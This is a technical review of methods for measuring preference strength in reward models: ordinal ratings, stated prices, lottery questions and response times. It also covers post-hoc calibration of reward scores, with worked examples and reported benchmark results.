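*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to assign each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training raises this chance for the preferred answer. An answer's final score is its average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities.

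Although the ratings are numbers, training on preferences alone determines only their order. Suppose A gets a 7 with 60 percent probability and a 5 otherwise, while B always gets a 6. A wins 60 percent of the time and has the higher average, at 6.2. If the 5 were relabeled as a 2, A would still win 60 percent of the time, but its average would fall to 5.0, below B's. The training loss would be the same in both cases, so equal spacing from 1 to 9 is an assumption the developer makes only by taking the average.

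The paper's method can also use labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" for individual answers. These guide the ratings into the bands 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3, which gives the scores a common level across prompts. The labels improved calibration, and in the 32-billion-parameter model they cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. On four ranking benchmarks, the model averaged 74.2 percent without the labels and 73.9 percent with them, compared with 71.3 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. A developer could use the bands to set a cut-off between bad and normal answers, but the bands do not show whether moving from bad to normal matters more than moving from normal to good.

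### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum proved that knowing which answers are better is not always enough to identify the best model. They therefore measured how much better one answer is than another by asking labellers the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements of answers from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

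The five labellers were a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. They earned about 15 dollars an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with each other. They reported that stating a price made each label take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer, an anecdotal estimate that suggests the method adds little labelling time. On a small set of shared examples, they had a "congruence" of about 67 percent, a term the paper does not define. If it means agreement on which answer is better, chance alone would produce 50 percent.

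Whitfill and Slocum collected some labels as amounts of money. They also tried giving a reference improvement the value 1 and asking for all other values relative to it. The dataset includes both kinds of label, so its raw numbers do not all have the same unit.

The reward model then learns by regression. If w is the stated value of the improvement, the loss on a pair is

L = (r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)².

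For a value of 3, the loss is 0 when the gap is 3 and 1 when the gap is 2 or 4. The logistic loss would keep falling as the gap grew. When several people value the same pair, the gap that minimizes the average loss is the average of their values, counting a preference for the other answer as negative. In the earlier example of a mild majority that outvotes a strong minority, regression would rank the minority's answer first because it has the higher average utility.

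Prompt offsets still cancel in this loss, but this does no harm when choosing between models. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with complete data, maximising the learned reward always selects the best available model. The proof assumes that people state their true values and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them.

One labeller in the dataset valued a full explanation of data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. Another pair had a value of 0.13, because both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was just more formal and informative. These values are sensible, but the examples do not test the hardest case for votes, where people agree equally often about a pair with a trivial difference and a pair with a vital one.

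Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the values contradict the Bradley-Terry model, because across the dataset they are more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. But the model assumes a logistic curve only for the errors people make on a given pair. It makes no assumption about how gaps vary from one pair to another, and would still fit if every pair in a dataset had a gap of 1. A proper test would collect many votes on each of several pairs and check whether the win rates rise with the stated values as the curve predicts.

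### Do stated values lead to better models?

The experiments compare ordinary DPO, which uses only the order, with CDPO, which trains the policy's implied reward gaps to match the stated values. On new pairs, the squared difference between implied gaps and stated values was 56 percent smaller with CDPO. Pure noise would not be predictable, so the values must contain something a model can learn. But only CDPO is trained to reduce this error, so the size of its advantage is hard to interpret. Multiplying DPO's gaps by the best constant before measuring the error would have made the comparison fairer.

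Another test checked whether the values predict which model labellers prefer overall. Labellers saw two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough to judge the models as a whole. They compared and valued the answers to each prompt, then said which model they preferred. Across 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 90.3 percent of the time and DPO 83.3 percent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16. The counts add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when the labeller had no preference.

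This is the best evidence for the method, because it uses human judgements of whole models and the difference is statistically significant. It shows that people's stated values are consistent with their own overall choices, but not that they would be consistent with the choices of another person or of a developer who cares about different things. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results, which may make the advantage look larger than it is. DPO was right in five cases out of six, so the order of the answers was often sufficient in this small setting.

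The second experiment replaced people with a reward model that defined the true value of each answer. CDPO learned from the exact gaps between these values, while DPO learned only which answer had the higher one. CDPO raised the average true reward 50 percent more than DPO did, and had raised it more after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them as ordinal labels. But the experiment tested only exact values, and people's estimates contain errors and biases that could remove much of CDPO's advantage.

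In the third experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
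| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO on substance and worse on style, with no real change in overall accuracy, as one would expect if it gave priority to large improvements. But both models' overall accuracy was close to chance, and on important differences both did slightly worse than chance. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by only 2.1 percentage points, a relative increase of 55 percent, and the paper reports no margin of error for it. Results also varied greatly with the strength of the KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO's overall accuracy was 65 percent and DPO's was 50, while with 0.25 both fell to 34 percent. CDPO was ahead on the weighted measures at all three settings, which supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

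### What a stated price leaves out

The annotators in these experiments said what they would pay but didn't pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics research to argue that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. Exaggerating every value by the same factor wouldn't affect how models rank, but exaggerating more on some subjects than others would be a problem. If people overstate what they would pay for medical accuracy because it sounds responsible, but not what they would pay for a better poem, the value of one improvement relative to the other will be wrong.

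The value of money also differs between people and situations. Someone with little to spend may offer 50 cents for an improvement, while a richer person who cares about it less offers 5 dollars. Labellers also price answers to questions that other people asked, so a correct drug dose is worth little to a labeller who does not take the drug, unless they imagine being the user.

The price a person would pay for an answer can also leave out harm to third parties. Someone who wants to break into a house might pay more for detailed instructions than for a refusal, and a reward model trained on that value would learn to prefer the instructions. The theorem concerns the preferences of the developer, who presumably wants to count the harm to others. Labellers would have to be told to count it too. Their values would then express a judgement about what matters to society, and a personal price is an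 odd measure of that.

Asking about whole models avoids some of these problems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models about several subjects. They ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each. People actually buy subscriptions, and the price of one covers good and bad answers together. But a price for a model is much less informative for training than a price for an answer, because it doesn't show which of the model's answers made it worth more.

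### Choosing between chances of improvement

Lottery questions would avoid money altogether. A developer could offer an annotator a choice between two changes to a model. One is certain to improve a clumsy poem, and the other has a probability p of correcting a dangerous dose. If the annotator finds them equally attractive at p = 5 percent, then

0.05 · (value of correcting the dose) = value of improving the poem,

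so the correction is worth 20 times as much. Because the question involves two prompts, it supplies the exchange rate that comparisons within a prompt leave open. It also resembles the developer's own problem, which is to choose between policies that make different mistakes with different probabilities.

Whitfill and Slocum propose lottery choices for future work, and annotators of language models' answers seem to have been asked such questions rarely or never so far. The closest work is in other fields. *IncVNM* (2026) describes a recommender system for products with uncertain outcomes that estimates a user's utility function from the products they click on. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) deals with people who sometimes choose the lottery they value less. It finds the utility function that makes the observed choices most probable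 and proves that this estimate approaches the true function if the questions are suitable. Its numerical tests used a simulated decision-maker, so they do not show how well people would answer.

The main drawback of using lotteries for labelling is that each pair requires several choices. An annotator can give a price in one reply, but a choice between lotteries shows only whether their point of indifference is above or below p. A developer could locate that point to within one percentage point after seven choices by halving the remaining range each time, provided the annotator made no mistakes. This would be too slow for 25,000 pairs, but it might be practical for a few dozen reference improvements, which annotators could then compare with other improvements.

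When one improvement is far more important than another, the annotator has to judge very small probabilities. If correcting the dose were worth 400 times as much as improving the poem, the annotator would have to judge a chance of 1 in 400. Comparing both with an improvement of intermediate importance can help. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) explains that the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions allow us to replace part of a lottery with anything the person finds equally attractive. So if improving the poem is worth a 5 percent chance of correcting a wrong date, and correcting the date is worth a 5 percent chance of correcting the dose, then improving the poem is worth a 0.25 percent chance of correcting the dose. But errors in the two judgments multiply, so if each ratio of 20 could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the combined ratio of 400 could be anywhere from about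 180 to 900.

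## Can response times reveal how strong a preference is?

Stating a price or the strength of a preference takes annotators extra effort, and they may exaggerate. A labelling website can record how long each choice takes without any extra effort from them. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are close to indifferent. Psychologists have observed this pattern in decisions such as choosing between foods. A vote for answer A after two seconds may therefore reflect a stronger preference than a vote for A after twenty.

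### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have long used to explain simple choices, treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence:

1. The evidence starts at zero.
2. It moves at an average rate v, called the drift, which equals the person's utility for A minus their utility for B. Random noise, with a variance of 1 per unit of time, pushes it up and down along the way.
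3. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches a boundary at +a first, and B if it reaches −a first.

A more cautious person has a higher a, which makes their choices slower but more consistent. The model implies that

P(A) = σ(2av), and mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av),

where tanh(av) is the chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, with the gap multiplied by 2a. The second follows from the evidence at the moment of choice, which is +a or −a and averages a · tanh(av). Since the evidence moves at an average rate of v, the mean time must be that average divided by v. When v is zero, the mean time is a².

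*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) works out how much information the times add. The last column of this table applies its formulas to a single pair of options with a known boundary of 1:

| Drift v | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time | Untimed votes as informative about v as one timed vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
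| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Raising v from 2 to 3 adds only 1.6 percentage points to the chance of choosing A, but it cuts the mean response time by almost a third. Response times therefore add little when people are close to indifferent and are most useful for strong preferences, where votes are nearly unanimous and the Bradley-Terry gap is hardest to estimate.

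To estimate v from data, one can count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. Dividing the two formulas then gives

v/a = average choice / average decision time.

In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, adding response times in this way made it easier to find a person's favourite option. But computing the averages requires several votes on the same pair, which preference datasets rarely have. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adapts the idea to neural reward models, using a loss designed so that small errors in the model of response times do not bias the learned reward.

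### Ranking comparisons by speed

Twenty seconds may be fast for one annotator and slow for another, so *ResponseRank* compares response times, like stated strengths, only within groups, such as choices by the same annotator about texts of similar length. It uses only the order of the times, so it does not have to assume a formula relating seconds to utility.

Suppose an annotator made two choices in one group. Let s₁ be the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the faster choice, and s₂ the gap in the slower one. Training maximises

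[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] · [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The first factor is large when s₁ is the largest of s₁, s₂ and zero, and the second is large when s₂ is above zero. The product is therefore large when both chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones, with a wider gap for the faster choice. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the loss (the negative logarithm of this product) is 0.72, and swapping them raises it to 1.53. With only one choice in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

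Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proved in 1955 that the order of utility differences determines a cardinal scale, unique up to a shift and a positive rescaling, if the set of options is rich enough and certain consistency conditions hold. To apply this result to a reward model, response times would have to correctly rank utility differences across comparisons from different prompts.

The first tests used simulated people, so the true utilities were known. Each training set had only 50 comparisons, divided into five groups whose members responded at different speeds. To measure whether a model had learned the sizes of the gaps, the researchers calculated the correlation between true and predicted gaps, ignoring which option was better. These are the average correlations over 100 runs when a drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times:

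| Training method | Correlation with true gap sizes |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 0.50 |
| ResponseRank, times compared within groups | 0.56 |
| ResponseRank, times compared across groups | 0.33 |
| ResponseRank, times shuffled at random | 0.23 |

Using response times helped, but using them without accounting for differences in speed between groups was worse than not using them at all. The benefit was larger, at 0.68 against 0.53, when the simulated response times followed the utility gaps more closely.

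The results on real data were poor. The MultiPref dataset has four judgements on each pair of answers, from a pool of 227 annotators, and records how long each judgement took. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one judgement per pair and averaged the results over 30 runs:

| Information used to rank the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
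| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than random numbers as a measure of preference strength, and both did worse than using no information about strength. The method does work when it has good information about strength, since annotator agreement raised the score by 3 points. But agreement is a win rate based on four votes, so it has the same limits as other win rates when used to measure importance.

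One likely reason is that the recorded time covered the whole task. Besides choosing an answer, annotators rated the strength of their preference, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons. Even among judgements by the same annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. Also controlling for length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. A simpler task might give better results, but this experiment offers no evidence that response times help to train a language model's reward model.

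### Recovering an average from anonymous votes

Response times could also help when people disagree. In the earlier example, a majority that prefers A by 0.3 outvotes a minority that prefers B by 0.9. The temperature β was 5, so the boundary a is β/2 = 2.5. With that boundary, the drift-diffusion model predicts a mean decision time of 5.3 for the majority and 2.7 for the minority, so the minority's faster decisions would show that its preference is stronger.

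Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to use this difference even if every vote comes from a different anonymous person. They replace each vote with

z · w(t),

where z is +1 for A and −1 for B, t is the decision time, and w is a weight that is larger for faster choices. The average of these numbers estimates the population's average utility difference.

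The method works because, for a person with a given drift, the model makes the choice and the time statistically independent. The average of z · w(t) for such a person is therefore the average of z, which is tanh(av), times the average of w(t). If w(t) averages v/tanh(av), the product is exactly v. Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth function does this for every v:

w(t) = Σ (c_k²/t − 1) · exp(−c_k²/2t) / Σ (−1)^k · c_k · exp(−c_k²/2t), with c_k = (2k + 1)a.

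Both sums run over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For fast choices, the first terms dominate and w(t) is close to a/t − 1/a. With a boundary of 1, the weights are:

| Decision time | Weight of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the example with a disagreeing minority, majority votes would have an average weight of 0.47 and minority votes 0.92. The estimate would approach the true average difference of −0.06, and B would win.

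The weights depend on the boundary, which the researchers estimate from the fastest choices. Let L(λ) be the average of e^(−λt) over all votes. When λ is large, slow choices contribute almost nothing to this average, and log L(λ) is close to a constant minus a√(2λ). Subtracting the value at 4λ removes the constant:

a ≈ (log L(λ) − log L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, regressing z · w(t) on the differences in features across many pairs of answers recovers the population's average weights. With unlimited data, choosing the answer with the highest estimated average utility gives a distortion of 1, meaning no loss of average utility, whereas using votes alone can reduce average utility by a factor of about β/2.

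Simulations agreed with the theory. The new method's error kept falling as simulated votes increased, up to a million on one pair or ten million on pairs with four features, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller payment today and 10 dollars after a delay of up to a year. They scored how closely each method recovered the average relative importance of money and delay, with 1 as a perfect match. With 5,000 votes, the new method reached about 0.998, and the Bradley-Terry fit levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

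That is a small improvement on a problem with only two features. The target was the average of Bradley-Terry fits to each participant's choices, and this average gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. The test therefore shows that response times help to reproduce an average that many choices per person would give, but it did not independently measure how much people cared or include any language-model answers.

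### Different people, different boundaries

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries differ, their estimate approaches the lowest one in the population. Suppose some annotators have a boundary of 1 and more careful ones a boundary of 2. A careful annotator's choice after 2 units of time should have a weight of 0.50, but it would get 0.004, so the method would almost ignore the most careful annotators. Estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task, would help only if people within a group had similar boundaries.

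Knowing each person's boundary is still not enough to compare strength of preference between people. Response times can distinguish someone who cares a lot from someone who merely chooses consistently, which votes alone cannot do, but only if we assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If one person's drift, boundary and noise are all three times as large as another's, the two people choose each option equally often and take equally long to do so. Neither votes nor response times can then show whether their preferences are equally strong or differ by a factor of three, so either conclusion is an assumption.

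### What else affects the clock

An annotator has to read two answers before choosing, and reading may take much longer than deciding. Small delays matter because a vote's weight falls quickly as the recorded time increases. With a boundary of 1, adding a delay of 0.3 to a decision time of 0.2 lowers the weight from 4 to 1. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a delay that is the same for every vote, but they leave random delays to future work. For long answers, they suggest adding a feature for reading difficulty to the regression.

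Slow websites, interruptions and tiredness also lengthen response times. Developers could reduce some of this noise by starting the timer after the annotator finishes reading. However, people often form their preference while they read, so the measured time might then exclude most of the decision.

Careless annotators are a more serious problem, because someone who clicks at random to finish sooner looks like someone with strong preferences. On MultiPref's own test data, *ResponseRank* did worse when it compared times across all annotators than when it used random rankings, and the paper suggests fast, low-quality work as one possible explanation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether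 something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Using response times would make this problem worse if people without an opinion answer quickly, because their answers would be treated as strong preferences.

A slow choice does not always mean a weak preference. *ResponseRank* cites research in which people deliberated longer over conflicting options that they valued highly. An annotator might take a long time over a medical answer because they care about getting it right. People can also change their speed on purpose, as some do in bargaining, and annotators might do the same if they knew that fast votes counted more.

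AI judges have no response time comparable to a person's. The time a language model takes depends on the hardware and on how much text it processes and writes. A model that reasons before its verdict may write more about some pairs than others, but the drift-diffusion model is no reason to treat the length of that reasoning as a measure of preference strength. Developers who use AI annotators would have to estimate preference strength from something else, such as the probability the annotator assigns to each verdict.

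### Fast choices and obvious differences

Even perfectly measured response times could fail to distinguish an obvious difference from an important one, just as win rates fail to distinguish a typo from a dangerous medical error. An annotator may spot the misspelling at once but need a minute to check the dose. Psychologists also apply the drift-diffusion model to judgements about what people see, where the drift reflects how easy a difference is to perceive. The model fits choices and response times in both perceptual and preference tasks, so a good fit does not show that the drift measures value.

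Xing's model of limited attention shows how the error would persist. If attention multiplies the drift as it multiplies the log-odds in that model, the earlier example gives a drift of 0.5 for the important difference that annotators tend to miss and 3 for the minor one they notice. With a boundary of one half, the win rates would be the same as before, and annotators would take 38 percent less time to decide when the difference was minor. Response times and votes would both make the minor difference look six times as large as the important one, because both depend on the same drift.

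Researchers could test whether response times reflect how serious an error is or just how easy it is to notice. They could add errors of known severity to otherwise good answers, including serious errors that are hard to notice and trivial ones that are easy to notice. If annotators reacted fastest to the obvious errors regardless of severity, response times would mainly measure visibility. If they reacted faster to severe errors than to equally noticeable trivial ones, response times would contain some information about importance that votes lack.

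## Can a trained reward model be recalibrated?

Strength labels, prices and response times all require new data from annotators. A developer who already has a trained reward model may want to correct its scores instead, which researchers call calibration. The word has several meanings in work on RLHF, as Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, and a model can be calibrated in one sense but not in another:

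| Meaning of "calibrated" | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicted win rates match observed ones | Answers with a predicted win rate of 80 percent win 80 percent of the time |
| Scores match an outside measure | Answers that score 4 have an average human rating of 4 |
| Scores have the same distribution on every prompt | On every prompt, a tenth of the starting model's answers score above 0.9 |

### Accurate win rates

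A Bradley-Terry model predicts a win rate of 80 percent when one answer scores 1.39 points above another. If such answers win only 70 percent of the time, the gap should be 0.85. Multiplying all scores by 0.61 would correct this prediction, and all others if the model exaggerates every gap by the same factor. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces σ(gap) with σ(a · gap + b) and estimates a and b from labelled pairs. Peng and colleagues used it to convert *WildReward*'s score gaps into confidence levels.

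Accurate win rates don't show that reward gaps measure importance, because annotators may notice a spelling mistake as reliably as a dangerous drug dose. If they choose the better answer 90 percent of the time in both cases, a model with a reward gap of 2.2 on every pair is calibrated. Yet a policy that corrects two spelling mistakes and introduces one dangerous dose would gain reward overall. Platt scaling can't fix this, because the predicted win rates are already right.

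A reward model can be calibrated and still be useless. If it gives every answer the same score, it predicts that the first answer in each pair has a 50 percent chance of winning. When the answers appear in random order, this matches the actual win rate.

Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to turn a model's four scores into each answer's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise requirements.

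### Replacing scores with ranks

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives scores the same distribution on every prompt by replacing each score with a rank. The rank is the share of the starting model's answers to that prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. An answer that outscores 90 of 100 others gets 0.9. Any increasing transformation of the original scores leaves the ranks unchanged, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. Ranking therefore removes the prompt offset and the unit, but also the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

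In practice, they estimate the ranks from 100 answers to each prompt. Their error bound gives at least a 95 percent chance that all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of their true values.

Balashankar and colleagues also checked how unevenly ordinary scores are spread. A reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. On most prompts, the plot of scores against ranks was far from a straight line, by an amount that varied with the prompt. They call this miscalibration, but it need not be an error. If a prompt has many good answers and a few terrible ones, a model that predicts every win rate correctly will give most answers similar high scores.

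When ranks serve as the reward, KL-regularised training maximises the policy's win rate against the starting model. This is the same aim as IPO's if IPO draws its comparison answers from the starting model. Balashankar and colleagues then adapt the ranks to how people will use the policy. If a system will return the best of four answers, a policy that occasionally writes an excellent answer is more useful than one that is reliably decent. They therefore use the reward

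e^(10u),

where u is the rank. An increase from 0.9 to 1 now counts 55 times as much as an increase from 0.5 to 0.6.

For safety, they consider an attacker who samples several answers and keeps the most harmful. The reward is then −e^(−10u), so an increase in u from 0 to 0.1 counts about 150 times as much as one from 0.5 to 0.6. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the effect of such a curve doesn't depend on the reward model or the starting model. They could therefore choose the curves by calculation, without training a policy for each one.

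The tests used PaLM 2 models, with a larger reward model as the judge. When the trained and starting models each gave their best of four answers, the trained model's win rate was up to 3 percent higher than with the best earlier method for helpfulness, and up to 8 percent higher for summaries. When each gave its worst of four, the improvement in harmlessness was up to 5 percent. Using ranks without a further curve matched or beat earlier methods on the ordinary win rate. But a win rate counts only which answer is better, so these tests could not detect any harm from discarding the sizes of the reward gaps.

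An example shows what ranking discards. Suppose the starting model has five equally likely answers to each of two prompts, and the worst answer about the drug is dangerous:

| | Worst | Second worst | Middle | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a poem | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Scores for a drug dose | −8.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Ranks on both prompts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

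Replacing the dangerous answer with the next one up now gains 0.2, the same as replacing the weakest poem with an almost identical one. The curve for worst-case safety doesn't help, because it penalises the weakest poem as heavily as the dangerous dose. The log-sigmoid-centred transformation, with the middle answer as the reference, would keep a gap of 8.5 for the dose and 0.05 for the poem.

Sampling also discards information about rare failures. An answer that scores below all 100 sampled answers gets a rank of 0, whether it is slightly worse than them or catastrophic.

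### Matching Chatbot Arena ratings

Some reward models systematically overrate the answers of particular language models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found this by comparing average reward scores on 805 prompts with ratings from Chatbot Arena. The scores broadly matched the ratings, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preferences, sometimes scored higher than much stronger models.

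Arena ratings imply how often one model should beat another:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((reference model's rating − model's rating)/400)).

A model rated 100 points below the reference model on Arena should beat it 36 percent of the time. If a reward model scores the lower-rated model's answers 1.5 points above the reference model's on every prompt, it implies a win rate of 82 percent. Subtracting 2.08 from the lower-rated model's scores would reduce the predicted win rate to 36 percent. In real data, the score gap varies across prompts, so CHARM finds the single offset that makes the average predicted win rate match the Arena figure.

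CHARM then relabels the pairs using the corrected scores and trains the reward model on the new labels. With an offset of −2.08, an answer that led by 3 points still wins, but one that led by 1 point now loses.

Zhu and colleagues applied this to answers from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o mini to 20,000 prompts. As a control, they also retrained each reward model on the same pairs without correcting the labels. The table gives average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can recognise the better of two answers despite differences in style:

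| Reward model | Before retraining | Uncorrected labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| GRM | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Mistral | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| BTRM | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

Correcting the labels raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points compared with the control. Skywork, which had overrated the Gemma model the most, also gained the most, and its accuracy on chat questions rose from 68.7 to 73.9 percent. BTRM, which had the smallest mismatch with the Arena ratings, ended slightly below its original accuracy. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, the models' accuracy changed by −0.3 to 4.6 points from the originals.

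The correction also helped in training a language model. Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs labelled by the Skywork reward model, with and without the correction. The model followed 74.5 percent of IFEval instructions under lenient scoring after training with the correction, 72.3 percent after training without it, and 72.1 percent before training.

However, a single offset is a crude correction. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in winning answers as in losing ones. Afterwards they appeared 0.6 times as often, so the new labels may have replaced a bias towards emojis with a bias against them. The mismatch with Arena ratings also varied by prompt type, and was much larger for factual questions than for mathematics. Using a separate offset for each of six prompt types raised Skywork's RM-Bench score to 72.3 percent, compared with 71.4 percent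 for a single offset in the same experiment.

Even a perfect match with Arena ratings would not make the scores measure importance, because the ratings themselves come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to people's votes. The ratings use a different unit. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1, so one point of reward corresponds to about 174 rating points. CHARM aligns one preference scale with another, so if Arena voters consistently favour a pleasant style, the corrected reward model will tend to favour it too.

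### Subtracting the effect of length

Reward models often favour long answers. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct this without retraining by assuming that

score = quality + b(length).

They estimate b from the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest lengths the most weight, and subtract it from each answer's score. Suppose answers of about 400 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of about 1,600 characters score 2.2. A short answer's score of 1.3 becomes 0.3, and a long answer's score of 2.0 becomes −0.2, so the short answer now ranks higher.

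The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better for some prompts, it also removes some of the reward for their quality. Prompt offsets could distort the estimate too. If a reward model gives high scores to all answers to essay requests, which are usually long, the method would count this as an effect of length and penalise long answers to other prompts.

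Huang and colleagues tested the correction on 33 reward models. The version that also included a fixed penalty for length raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 percentage points and reduced the typical strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. When they trained language models on pairs chosen by the corrected scores instead of the original ones, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was higher by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 and 7 points for Gemma 2.

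Subtracting a known distortion, such as the effect of response length, does not determine the unit of a reward model's scores. Doubling every original score would double both the estimated length effect and the gaps between corrected scores.

### Fitting scores to ratings and outcomes

To give the scores a unit other than log-odds, a developer needs an outside measure, such as human ratings or the share of answers that are correct. Raw scores often match such measures poorly. *RewardVerse* (2026) converted the scores of six video reward models to a common scale from 1 to 5. For most of the models, the converted scores either clustered in a narrow range or were clearly above or below human ratings.

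Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of converting an AI judge's scores into human ratings on a five-point scale. Quantile matching worked best overall. If 70 percent of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, and 70 percent of human ratings are 3 or lower, it converts a 4 into a 3. On new answers from the same five datasets, the conversion reduced the typical error by 31 percent, to 0.53 points. The rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.49, so the conversion corrected the scale but not the judge's ranking. Matching the distribution of human ratings is a weak test of a judge, because quantile matching could give even random scores that distribution.

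Correcting the average score can unintentionally change the gaps between scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted AI judges' scores to 300 expert-panel scores using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The judges had been too strict, so the correction raised their scores to the right average. Because scores were still capped at 5, the correction also compressed their range.

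Measured outcomes can give the gaps between rewards a clearer meaning. *SCRIBE* (2026) trains language models to use software tools and has a judge score each step towards a goal from 0 to 3. For each type of step, it measures how often the model completes the whole task after each score, and adjusts the rewards accordingly. If the model succeeds as often after a 2 as after a 3, the reward for a 2 goes up. The spacing of the rewards then depends on the chance of completing the task instead of the judge's choice of numbers.

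*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses the probability that an answer is correct as the reward. A language model estimates this probability without seeing the reference answer, and Platt scaling corrects the estimate using answers known to be right or wrong. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 then means ten more correct answers in a hundred, as does a rise from 0.7 to 0.8. The probability does not measure how much a correct answer matters, which may differ between prompts.

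They also applied σ to the individual scores of a Bradley-Terry model. Of the answers this gave a probability of 90 percent, only 47 percent were correct, as expected, because each score includes an arbitrary offset for its prompt. Even after calibration with 100 labels, the Bradley-Terry model predicted correctness less accurately than their own model, although it did better on two benchmarks built from preference pairs.

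### New prompts and new policies

A correction fitted to one set of answers may fail on another, and reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers. To test this, Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their correction to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems from four older models, then kept it fixed while they trained Qwen3-1.7B. Across 25,600 answers from the model in training, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of 7 percentage points. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent when trained with the reference answers and 72.8 percent with random rewards.

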